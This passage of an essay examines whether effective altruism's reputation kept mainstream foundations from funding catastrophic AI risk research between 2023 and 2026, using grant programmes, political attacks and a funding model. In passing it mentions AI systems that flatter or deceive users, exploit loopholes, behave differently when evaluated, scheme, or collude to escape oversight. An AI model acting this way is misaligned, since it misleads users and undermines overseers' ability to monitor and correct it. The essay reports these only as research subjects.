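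In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Attorney General to investigate whether GovAI, a British organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), accused Europeans of trying to hold back American AI. A GovAI spokesperson told Reuters that GovAI was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (Business Day, *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*, 2024).

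This second letter, also on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), never mentions effective altruism. Cruz wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. People on the ethics side, by contrast, complained that GovAI's part of the field neglected such issues. Cruz did not distinguish between the two camps. He was at least as hostile to work on bias and disinformation, which conventional foundations had supported for years, as to work on catastrophe. A foundation frightened by his letters would therefore have had to worry first about its existing AI grants.

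Cruz was in the minority when he wrote and could not issue subpoenas on his own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive, had more power after he became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, and he did criticize effective altruism by name.

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics of the industry. In November Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion of effective altruist money to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI.

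Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI would do more good than harm.

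Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, but Sacks's claim that it created the distrust doesn't follow. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the campaign had worked as Sacks described, extinction would probably be high on the public's list of worries. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work.

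Sacks kept up the attack in January 2026, when he equated demands for more safety measures with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance (Fortune, 2026).

A foundation's reaction to all this probably depended on its politics. Many large American foundations lean left, and some of their officers may have viewed AI safety more favorably after Trump's adviser attacked it. Other foundations had reason to avoid attention. Vice President JD Vance had publicly threatened the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations in September 2025, and a foundation in that position might well have avoided a new dispute with the White House over AI. It would have feared the government, which any grant for strict AI regulation could have provoked, whether or not effective altruists were involved.

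### Damage, distance and decisions

In September 2026 Ben Smith of Semafor asked Berger, by then chief executive of Coefficient Giving, about the effective altruist label. Berger said that it "definitely has a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits. Much of his staff came from outside the movement, he said, although Coefficient still paid for a lot of its infrastructure (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

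The damage changed how people close to the movement presented themselves. In March 2023 Berger brought together a small group of its senior figures to discuss whether to recruit people under the movement's name or under the names of particular causes. They rated the harm from FTX and related events at 4.5 on average, on a scale where 10 meant catastrophic damage. Nearly all wanted a larger share of outreach to focus on causes such as AI risk, and nearly all thought it best to avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism for now. Nobody wanted to give up the name. Open Philanthropy's team for this work was already planning to shift money towards outreach on specific causes, partly because of FTX and partly because AI was advancing quickly and worry about it had become more respectable.

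Some researchers began to avoid the term "AI safety". Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, told Politico that he no longer wanted to use it for his work because effective altruists had made it "a tainted word". This is evidence that the movement's reputation affected the subject's. But Dobbe continued his research under a different label, and a funder could have supported such research under a different label too.

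This distancing also makes foundations' decisions harder to interpret. Suppose a group with old ties to effective altruism removes the name from its website and then applies to a conventional foundation. If the foundation refuses, the group can't tell whether an officer found the connection anyway. A grant would be ambiguous too, because the officer may not have noticed the connection or may not have cared about it. The senior figures who met in 2023 were mainly worried about recruits, so their caution isn't evidence that foundations were refusing anyone.

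There is much less evidence about actual funding decisions. No conventional foundation seems to have said, then or since, that it turned down work on catastrophic AI risk because of FTX, the OpenAI board or the political attacks, and no leaked memo or former officer's account of such a decision seems to have surfaced. The closest case is the dispute over RAND, in which the funder wanted to pay.

Some institutions with reputations to protect worked with the movement's organisations after the scandal, as Carnegie did in its nuclear consortium. OpenAI's chief strategy officer questioned the motives of safety groups in 2025, but the next year the company brought in Redwood Research to help analyse an attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. But OpenAI was hiring experts in an emergency, so its choice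 doesn't prove that a foundation would have paid for research on AI catastrophe.

The best testimony that a funder pulled back for reputational reasons concerns Good Ventures, which had funded more of the field than anyone else.

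## 2023 to 2026: what established foundations and governments chose to fund

While Good Ventures was growing more cautious, conventional foundations were moving into AI. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, some of the largest in America had announced a joint commitment of more than $200 million. Their spending is the best available test of the deterrence claim, because a foundation that has set aside millions for AI has to decide which dangers to spend the money on, and it usually gives some explanation. In 2015, a foundation could stay out of AI safety simply because it had no interest in AI.

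### Two coalitions

Ten philanthropies announced the first commitment in November 2023: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Open Society, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Kapor, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. According to the Ford Foundation, they took their five aims from Vice President Kamala Harris, who had set them out that day. The aims were to protect democracy and rights, use AI in the public interest, strengthen workers' position, make AI companies more transparent and accountable, and support international rules. At least some of the money was for work already under way.

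The foundations did not mention extinction or loss of human control. They came closest in listing "national and international security" among the things AI threatened and in promising to support interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Safety researchers also work on interpretability, but the foundations listed it with concerns about racial bias and monopoly power, as a way to hold companies accountable.

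Six of the ten (Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar Network, Mozilla and Kapor) founded Humanity AI in October 2025 with the Mellon, Doris Duke and Lumina foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. They committed $500 million over five years, an average of $10 million a year each. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate implies that philanthropists spent $450 million to $750 million on AI safety and security in 2024. The coalition's planned total of $100 million a year is between an eighth and a quarter of that.

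Humanity AI's five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A programme on catastrophic risk could have fitted under security, but when the MacArthur Foundation announced the coalition, the examples it gave were driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The founders acknowledged public worry about national security but did not specify the danger.

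The grants so far follow the priorities closely. In February 2026 MacArthur announced $10 million of its own grants to support the coalition's aims. MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, to expand its work on AI and national security. MacArthur also gave the London School of Economics $2 million for a forum on AI and the social sciences, according to EdCentral's *LSE to launch Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences*.

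The members' pooled fund made its first grants that May, worth $8 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists them all. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society that gives communities a say in how AI is built and used, starting with meetings in public libraries. The ten included groups working on civil liberties, journalism, student rights and the power of technology companies, as well as Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI have remits broad enough that they could cover catastrophic risk, but Ford describes their grants without mentioning it.

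In September 2026 the coalition offered a further $10 million to groups led by the communities that AI affects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) limits the money to education, labour and the arts, so this round does not cover security or democracy. It excludes projects that consist mainly of research, which rules out most technical safety work. It also prioritises open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many people who worry about catastrophic misuse would object to this, because nobody can recall such a model once it is released.

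### The reasons they gave

Foundation leaders have been most explicit about distrusting the AI industry. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said in October 2025 the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies" and their leaders. Michele Jawando, president of Omidyar Network, said people had to steer the technology, not the other way around. MacArthur wants the public to understand that Silicon Valley's vision of AI is not inevitable.

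Some of this distrust goes back to OpenAI, which began as a charity and became a business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) opens with a question that major foundations ask Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI: "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" An outsider would find it hard to tell a foundation's distrust of AI companies from distrust of effective altruism, because AI safety had such close ties to OpenAI and its rivals.

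Omidyar Network's record shows that the distrust has limits. It supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's change of status. But in 2024 it bought a stake in Anthropic, with the stated goal of holding the company to its ethical commitments. It also funds EleutherAI, as does Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder. That overlap evidently did not deter Omidyar Network, although EleutherAI's work on open models and transparency was a natural fit for it anyway.

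None of the foundations argued publicly that AI catastrophe was too speculative to fund, but the 2023 coalition emphasised "significant and tangible harms", especially to marginalised communities. This suggests its members preferred to work on dangers they could already document. Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, wanted "seat belts and catalytic converters" for AI, such as tools that detect faked videos and systems for auditing models. Those remedies address known problems, and a funder can check whether they work.

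Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told the Chronicle that most foundations were pressing their grantees to adopt AI to become more efficient when they should have been prioritizing safety testing. If she is right, much of philanthropy had not yet considered which AI risks to fund.

Nobody in these announcements and interviews mentioned effective altruism. This is only weak evidence that the link had no effect, since a coalition that hopes to recruit more donors has good reason not to say whom it dislikes. No former programme staff seem to have spoken publicly about these decisions.

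### How a new AI budget follows the old programmes

The way a large foundation spends new money helps explain these choices. Suppose a board votes $10 million a year for AI, and the president asks the programme directors what AI means for their work. The education director describes students using chatbots, the arts director talks about copyright, and the director for economic justice brings up automated hiring. Each then consults the organisations that the foundation already supports, whose judgement the staff trust. These grantees propose projects and recommend colleagues as advisers and reviewers. The list that reaches the board may contain thirty good proposals but none about losing control of AI, even though no one rejected that subject, because raising it was not part of anyone's job.

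Several public examples fit this description. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports that members of Humanity AI must make grants in at least one of five priority areas. Mellon could therefore stay with the humanities and Lumina with education. When Ford's president, Darren Walker, welcomed the 2023 initiative, he said that it built on years of work by organisations Ford already supported. The pattern also holds outside the coalitions. The Gates Foundation recently committed $1 billion to AI for healthcare, education and agriculture, according to dpa-AFX's *Gates Foundation Brings AI Leaders Together To Expand Access In Underrepresented Languages* (2026). It had already worked in these fields for many years.

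The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, shows the same process from a grantee's side. It has received money for AI-related work, or for work close to it, through several quite different programmes:

- Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2023) records $1 million over two years from its Cyber Program.
- The McGovern Foundation, which specialises in AI and data, pays for research on the risks and opportunities of the most advanced models. It renewed its support in March 2025, as IST announced in *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025).
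- Carnegie, whose interest is nuclear war, made a two-year grant in December 2025 for a course on AI and nuclear policy.
- The Future of Life Institute, which exists largely because of catastrophic risk, recommended $242,981, according to Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology*.

Conventional foundations were willing to fund a think tank that studied the dangers of powerful AI when the work fit one of their programmes. The Future of Life Institute's interest in the think tank did not stop them, though they may not have known or cared about it.

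MacArthur may also belong on the list. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that it gave IST $400,000 for work on risks from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. MacArthur does not seem to have confirmed the figure publicly, but it is at least possible given the tax-filing data summarised in Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*. Thirteen grantmakers gave IST $8.9 million between 2020 and 2024, and the three largest gave almost $8 million of that, leaving a little under $1 million from the other ten. If the grant is real, MacArthur had no rule against funding research on the dangers of advanced models. But $400,000 is small for a foundation that once spent around $15 million a year on nuclear risk.

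MacArthur's nuclear programme would also have been the obvious place to fund work on AI catastrophe, but it was closing just as the foundation began to spend more on AI. The timing was unlucky for people seeking MacArthur money for AI safety, and it had nothing to do with effective altruism.

Mission mismatch is only a partial explanation, because foundations write their own missions. When MacArthur announced Humanity AI, it was also hiring a director for a new Big Bet called AI Opportunity. It could have chosen any subject for that programme, and it chose the economy and the workforce. The founders of Humanity AI also decided for themselves what "security" would cover. Existing programmes explain why most of the money went to schools, jobs and the arts, but they don't fully explain why ten foundations with $500 million made no visible exception for catastrophic risk.

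An ideological preference for work on present harms could have produced the same list of grants. One of the $500,000 awards in May 2026 went to Gebru's institute. A foundation that shared her view of effective altruism would have been glad to support it. But Ford and MacArthur were already among its funders, so they may only have been returning to someone they knew, and the choice of grantees doesn't show which motive applied.

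### Who can judge a proposal

Even a foundation that wanted to make an exception would have needed someone who could tell good safety research from bad. Schmidt Sciences, a science funder set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, warned applicants in 2026 that it would reject new tests of AI systems if they lacked a credible argument for their validity. Applicants had to show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, that its results predict how a system will behave in real use, and that it will still work after developers start training their models to pass it. Assessing such an argument takes a specialist, and a programme officer with a background in theatre or housing will struggle even to choose one, because the experts disagree about which risks are real.

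Schmidt Sciences solves the problem with technical staff and outside reviewers. Mark Greaves, who runs its AI institute, has worked for decades on AI in government and non-profit programmes. Most foundations have nobody like him and would have to compete with AI companies to hire someone. Biderman told the Chronicle that these companies had tripled or quadrupled the pay of the EleutherAI staff they hired away.

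A lack of expertise has held back even an established funder of work on catastrophic risk. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025) explains that Carnegie funded a course on AI and nuclear policy because it believed most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lacked the technical fluency to judge how AI would affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. The course will train 25 to 30 people in mid-career. Although Carnegie had worked in the nuclear field for four decades, it had to pay to train experts before it could expect many good proposals.

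By late 2023, though, a foundation could rely on outside expertise by giving to the AI Safety Fund, which selects projects on its donors' behalf. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, runs the fund. Donors include the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences, AI companies and Jaan Tallinn, MIRI's longtime donor. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo Research for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Other grants fund work on biological threats and tests of the safeguards on language models.

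Packard, a member of both the 2023 initiative and Humanity AI, has helped to pay for research on one of the field's central fears. It gave through an intermediary, so it did not pick the projects and could describe its gift as support for safety testing in general. A foundation that feared for its reputation might choose to give this way, but it is unlikely to have chosen an intermediary whose other donors included Tallinn, one of the field's longest-standing funders. Packard also gave alongside AI companies, even though both coalitions are very wary of them.

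Lack of expertise is therefore a less convincing explanation after 2023 than before. It still explains why foundations seldom make such grants on their own, but not why more of them didn't join a shared fund as Packard did.

### Schmidt Sciences changes its rules

Schmidt Sciences put its position on catastrophic risk in writing three times in under two years. The first statement, *SAFE-AI* (2024), sets out the research agenda for a new safety programme and excludes research on catastrophic risk. Its examples of such risk are AI systems' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves and acquire resources. The last two are standard in researchers' scenarios for people losing control of AI, so the exclusion went well beyond weapons.

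Schmidt Sciences gave no reason for excluding catastrophic risk from the agenda, though it explained its four other exclusions at least briefly. It regarded red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as engineering rather than basic science. It left ethics and policy to separate grantmaking. It left out new safety methods because it expected them to emerge from the research it was already funding. It turned down formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system has a given property, partly because it doubted that the method would work on the largest models and partly because a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), planned to fund it.

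The remark about ARIA is rare direct evidence of crowding out, because a funder wrote that it was leaving a line of safety research to another funder. The other funder was a government, though, not Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences may likewise have decided to leave catastrophic risk to Open Philanthropy, but it didn't write that down, so other explanations remain possible, including discomfort with the subject's associations.

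The programme's behaviour makes discomfort less likely. Proposals were due by 8 November 2024 (Jean-Charles, 2024, *Call for Proposals*), and in February 2025 the programme announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists Bengio among the recipients, along with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about grand claims for AI. Schmidt Sciences also thanks the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, for computing power. A funder that wanted to avoid any association with the cause would be unlikely to name the Center in a press release. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropists, AI companies and governments all gave the field too little.

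The rules then changed quickly.

| Call | Size of grants | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | About $370,000 on average | Excluded without qualification |
| Spring 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Excluded only if unrelated to the call's subject |
| Spring 2026 | Up to $1 million, or from $1 million to over $5 million | No general exclusion |

The subject in 2025 was inference-time compute, the extra calculation that newer models perform while working towards an answer. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) excluded all research unrelated to this subject, whether or not it concerned catastrophic risk, so a proposal about catastrophe was no longer at a special disadvantage.

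In 2026 the programme moved much closer to the concerns of the field effective altruists had funded. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) covers why AI systems learn goals their developers did not intend, whether agents might collude to escape oversight, and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. It still excludes policy work, as well as tests of weapons-related or self-replication abilities if they require a security clearance or dangerous materials. The restriction on tests is practical and has little to do with whether catastrophe is a respectable subject. The agenda cites research by Paul Christiano and by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The call also appeared on the rationalist forum LessWrong, as *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*.

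The imaginary team whose proposal failed in 2018 wanted to test whether an AI system behaves well only while people are watching. Schmidt Sciences now lists that question as a priority, asking when models change their behaviour because they are being evaluated. The team could have applied for more than eight times the $600,000 it first sought.

The main change in between was in the evidence. In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences points to systems already in use that flatter their users, deceive them or exploit loopholes in their instructions. Effective altruism's reputation had not recovered over the same period, which included the attacks by Cruz and Sacks. If the association had kept Schmidt Sciences away from catastrophic risk, it would be surprising for the funder to move closer to the subject in those months. The timing supports the view that speculative evidence had been the main obstacle,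 perhaps along with the time a new programme needs to become established.

Schmidt Sciences counts as a mainstream funder, but its founders are living donors with a technology fortune and an unusually good understanding of AI. In temperament they may have more in common with Moskovitz and Tuna than with the board of the Ford Foundation, which dates from the 1930s.

### Public money

Governments had taken up the subject by then. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the country's main funder of basic science, ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which paid for research on how to guarantee that AI systems behave safely. Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest grantmaker, was its partner and co-funder. The two may have agreed to this before FTX collapsed, since such agreements take time to negotiate, but the NSF still went ahead with a public call for proposals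 in the months when the link with effective altruism was most embarrassing.

The NSF also funded AI research on other questions. With NIST, it gave $20 million to a four-university institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the institute's latest small grants, which are for work on safer drones, on the language people use to express trust in AI, and on helping local governments with AI policy. Schmidt Sciences also calls its subject "trustworthy AI", so readers can hardly tell from that phrase alone whether a funder supports research on catastrophic risk.

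Britain has paid for both kinds of work through one body. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) describes its first grants programme, which covered the effects of AI on people and society and excluded work on AI models themselves. For example, applicants could propose to counter misinformation by building trust in reliable sources, but not by making a model more accurate. These rules would have suited the members of Humanity AI. Roel Dobbe thought effective altruists had tainted the term "AI safety", but the institute still used his research in a programme with that term in its title.

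The institute's second programme, the Alignment Project, addresses the fear of losing control of AI. In February 2026 the British government announced that over £27 million was available for research on making advanced AI act as people intend, and awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* warns that without progress, powerful models could act in ways that are hard to predict or control. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Microsoft, a Canadian research institute and the Australian government. Most grants will be between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

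ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is more ambitious. It aims to surround powerful AI systems with mathematical models and proofs so that people can use them within verified limits. Few conventional foundations would fund research so unlikely to succeed, but Parliament created ARIA to take such risks. ARIA has since joined Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which will pay for research on the dangers of large numbers of AI agents interacting.

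These cases refute the broad claim that the link with effective altruism kept all respectable institutions away from the subject, but not a narrower claim about private foundations, because governments differ from foundations in relevant ways. Protecting the public from disaster is already part of a government's job, so this research fits its mission. The British institute also employs its own AI researchers, who can judge proposals. And a national science agency lends credibility to its partners, so it has less reason than a foundation to worry that they will harm its reputation.

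Public agencies have to consider their reputations because legislators control their budgets and can demand explanations in public, as the House Science Committee did when it learned of NIST's plans for RAND. Foundation boards don't face that kind of oversight. If anything, an agency takes a more direct risk than a foundation when it associates with a controversial movement, and the NSF and the Commerce Department took that risk anyway.

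If a foundation stayed away only because it feared embarrassment, it should have lost much of that fear once the British government, the NSF and Bengio had all vouched for the research. Yet catastrophic risk was not among the priorities that Humanity AI's founders announced in October 2025, nearly two years after Britain set up its institute. That counts against fear of embarrassment as the main reason for their choice. It is more consistent with the foundations following their existing missions, or thinking the subject a distraction from harms already happening. Existing missions seem to me the likelier explanation because they also explain the arts and education grants, but a foundation could easily have had both reasons. The coalition still has about four years to spend most of its money, and it hopes to recruit new members, whose missions may be different.

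The Pro-Human AI Coalition is already one point of contact. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped to start the coalition, which brings together more than 50 organisations from technology, philanthropy, advocacy and research. Its complaint that a handful of corporations is deciding everyone's future closely resembles Palfrey's. A foundation that would never create a programme on human extinction might well support some of the same people in a campaign against concentrated corporate power.

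## 2024 to 2026: whether concentrated funding sustains itself

The last step of the deterrence claim is that once a single donor pays for most of a field, the imbalance might by itself keep other funders away. Even a programme officer with nothing against effective altruism might hesitate to enter a field where one couple in California supplied more than half the money. If many officers hesitated for that reason, the couple's share would stay high and continue to deter others. The field could then remain dependent on a few donors long after people had forgotten how the dependence began.

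### The cycle, with numbers

The four steps of the claim form a cycle if a fifth leads back to the first. In that step, while foundations stay away, organisations in the field learn to write for the donors they have and hire people those donors trust. This makes them look even more like part of effective altruism, which gives the next foundation more reason to decline.

An example with invented numbers helps show when concentrated funding would sustain itself. Suppose effective altruists give 100 a year and outside funders could together give another 100. Each outside funder gives only while the effective altruist share of the total is below that funder's limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 50% to 90%.

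If outsiders gave *x* last year, the effective altruist share of funding was 100 ÷ (100 + *x*). This year outsiders will give 100 × (90% − that share) ÷ 40%, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

| Outsiders gave last year | Effective altruist share | Outsiders will give this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 83% | 17 |
| 25 | 80% | 25 |
| 50 | 67% | 58 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 |

If outside giving starts at 20, a few outside funders find the effective altruist share too high and leave. Their departure raises that share, which drives out more, and within three years no outside money remains. If outside giving starts at 50, it attracts more until it reaches 100. Outside giving therefore settles at 0 or 100, with a tipping point at 25, where the effective altruist share is 80%. Two fields with equally good research and identical funders could end up at opposite extremes because of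 an early accident.

Now suppose effective altruists double their giving to 200 while outsiders are still giving their full 100. The effective altruist share is 67%, so outside giving drops to 58, then 31, then 9, then nothing. It also ends at nothing from any other starting level. The field ends up with 200, the same as before, because the extra 100 from effective altruists only replaces the 100 lost from outsiders.

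The trap holds only if no outside funder is willing to give first. If limits range from 50% to 100%, and effective altruists again give 100, outside giving rises from 5 in the first year to about 10 in the next, then 17, then 30, and eventually 100.

Nobody has measured how large an effective altruist share of a field's funding other funders will tolerate, but some must tolerate a very large one. Hewlett gave to CSET when Open Philanthropy was paying for most of it, and the National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences both entered a field that Open Philanthropy dominated. Concentrated funding is therefore unlikely to keep every other funder out. But if the effective altruist share had been the main obstacle, these early gifts should have encouraged other foundations to follow, and few did. Either most foundations tolerate a much smaller share than these three funders, or something else,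 such as their missions, kept them away.

### The same figures without stigma

Crowding out can produce the same totals. Suppose outside funders have no opinion about effective altruism, believe the field can make good use of 200 a year, and pay for whatever effective altruists don't fund. They would give 100 when effective altruists give 100, and nothing when effective altruists give 200. Grant totals alone wouldn't distinguish these funders from the nervous ones in the first illustration.

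If the main donors cut back, funders who left because they thought the field had enough money would respond differently from those who were nervous about the link with effective altruism. Suppose effective altruists cut their funding from 200 units to 100. The first group would return and provide the missing 100. The nervous funders would stay away, because without outside money, effective altruists would still provide all of the field's funding.

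Crowding out depends on what funders believe about the field, whether or not they are right. In September 2026, *Open Thread 451* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists and effective altruists, told readers who wanted to donate to AI safety that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered". It made an exception for political candidates and some partisan organisations, which cannot take certain kinds of institutional money. If people this close to the field get that impression, a busy foundation officer probably would too.

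In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) describes three rounds of advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. There were plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them from groups whose needs were outgrowing what the fund could provide. A foundation that stayed out because the good projects already had money might therefore have been roughly right in 2021 but would have been wrong by 2025.

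Grantmaking staff were also scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, said that trouble hiring technical grantmakers had held back its giving, although it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. A conventional foundation that hired two good specialists would therefore have eased the shortage, even in a year when money was plentiful.

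Funding can become concentrated without stigma or crowding out, because donors with very large fortunes and a strong interest in a small field will probably dominate it anyway. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures. He and his wife gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and want to give away most of the rest as fast as they can, but the fortune keeps growing.

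Scarce funding is poor evidence of stigma, because a field can lack independent donors for other reasons, as seems to be the case in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no money, though Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable field. It attributes the shortage mostly to China's rules on philanthropy. A 2016 law places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, which welcomes private money for schools and hospitals but does not want independent groups setting the political agenda. American foundations face no such law, so the comparison is weak evidence about their motives.

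### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work, which created something like the cutback that would separate nervous funders from those who had thought the job was done. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, lists the areas as he saw them:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
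- the rationalist community, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI
- outreach to high-school students
- questions that would matter even if people learned to control AI, such as whether AI systems can have experiences.

Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Groups in areas it had stopped funding could apply for only about a quarter of the money available, and they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups.

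Moskovitz explained himself that year in a public exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. He wrote that he could not know all his grantees but was still responsible for them, reputationally and in other ways. Good Ventures had first tried to avoid only the grants that would cause trouble, but he had found no way to predict which ones would. It then cut whole areas that he had little conviction in and that had high potential for pain. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalists, even if supporting them seemed likely to do good on balance.

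Moskovitz thought reputational risk was only one of his reasons. He felt he had been fighting too many battles and wanted to save his energy for AI safety. He also disliked the rationalists' habit of making room for people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about something else, and did not want his money to encourage it. His reasons resemble both versions of the deterrence claim, that funders fear embarrassment and that they refuse to support a group whose values they reject.

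This is the best evidence in the record that a group can lose funding because of its associations. It comes from the donor himself, who admitted that the decision might mean giving up some good. Todd's list shows that the cuts reached organisations working on AI risk. But Moskovitz was withdrawing from rationalists, whom he knew well, and he kept funding most of the rest of the field. An officer at MacArthur has no such history with them. If anything, Good Ventures' continued funding suggests that a foundation could dislike the rationalists and still fund catastrophic AI risk research on a large scale.

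Other people in the discussion noticed that the cuts did not match the press coverage well. Most of the hostile articles had attacked work on catastrophic AI risk, which Good Ventures kept funding, and few had mentioned the areas it dropped. Moskovitz replied that he expected plenty of negative attention anyway but hoped for somewhat less.

Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about whether the field's odder ideas had put donors off. Habryka argued that these ideas had attracted Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and that dropping the ideas would drive such people away. Moskovitz doubted this, and suggested that the field might have built a much larger coalition in a different world. His suggestion is close to the deterrence claim, and he was the field's largest funder, but he offered it as an intuition and named no donor who had stayed away. Both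 could be right, since the same reputation can attract a few unusual donors and put off many ordinary ones.

The money that replaced Good Ventures' funding came mainly from people already close to the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in its 2024 round but gave over $19 million, according to Todd. Lightcone raised more than $1.1 million from supporters in a month. By 2026 Moskovitz himself had put money into Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new grant programme, as had Tallinn.

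Existing donors therefore gave more when a gap appeared, as crowding out predicts, but conventional foundations don't seem to have done so. That fits the idea that the link with effective altruism made these foundations nervous. It is a weak test, though, because few foundations had a reason to pay for LessWrong or for research on machines' feelings. The think tanks would be a better test, since conservative foundations already support many such groups. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether those foundations took over funding the think tanks' AI work.

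### An appeal for company

Todd said that even groups still eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it. (This figure is unrelated to the 80% in the illustration, which follows from invented limits.) A legislator or journalist can easily dismiss such a group as its funder's mouthpiece.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving a month later, conceded much of this in its October 2025 appeal for new donors. It said that in policy work, a group's funding sources affect its position and influence. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. It added that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI might not suit Good Ventures. Todd had noticed a similar problem outside the United States, where he thought probably more than 20 think tanks did not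 want to seem under an American organisation's influence.

The appeal is good evidence that the field's dominant funder thought its own dominance made it harder for some grantees to persuade governments and politicians. It contains no claim that the concentration had put off other foundations, and no sign of stigma attached to effective altruism in particular, since a European think tank would have the same difficulty with money from the Ford Foundation.

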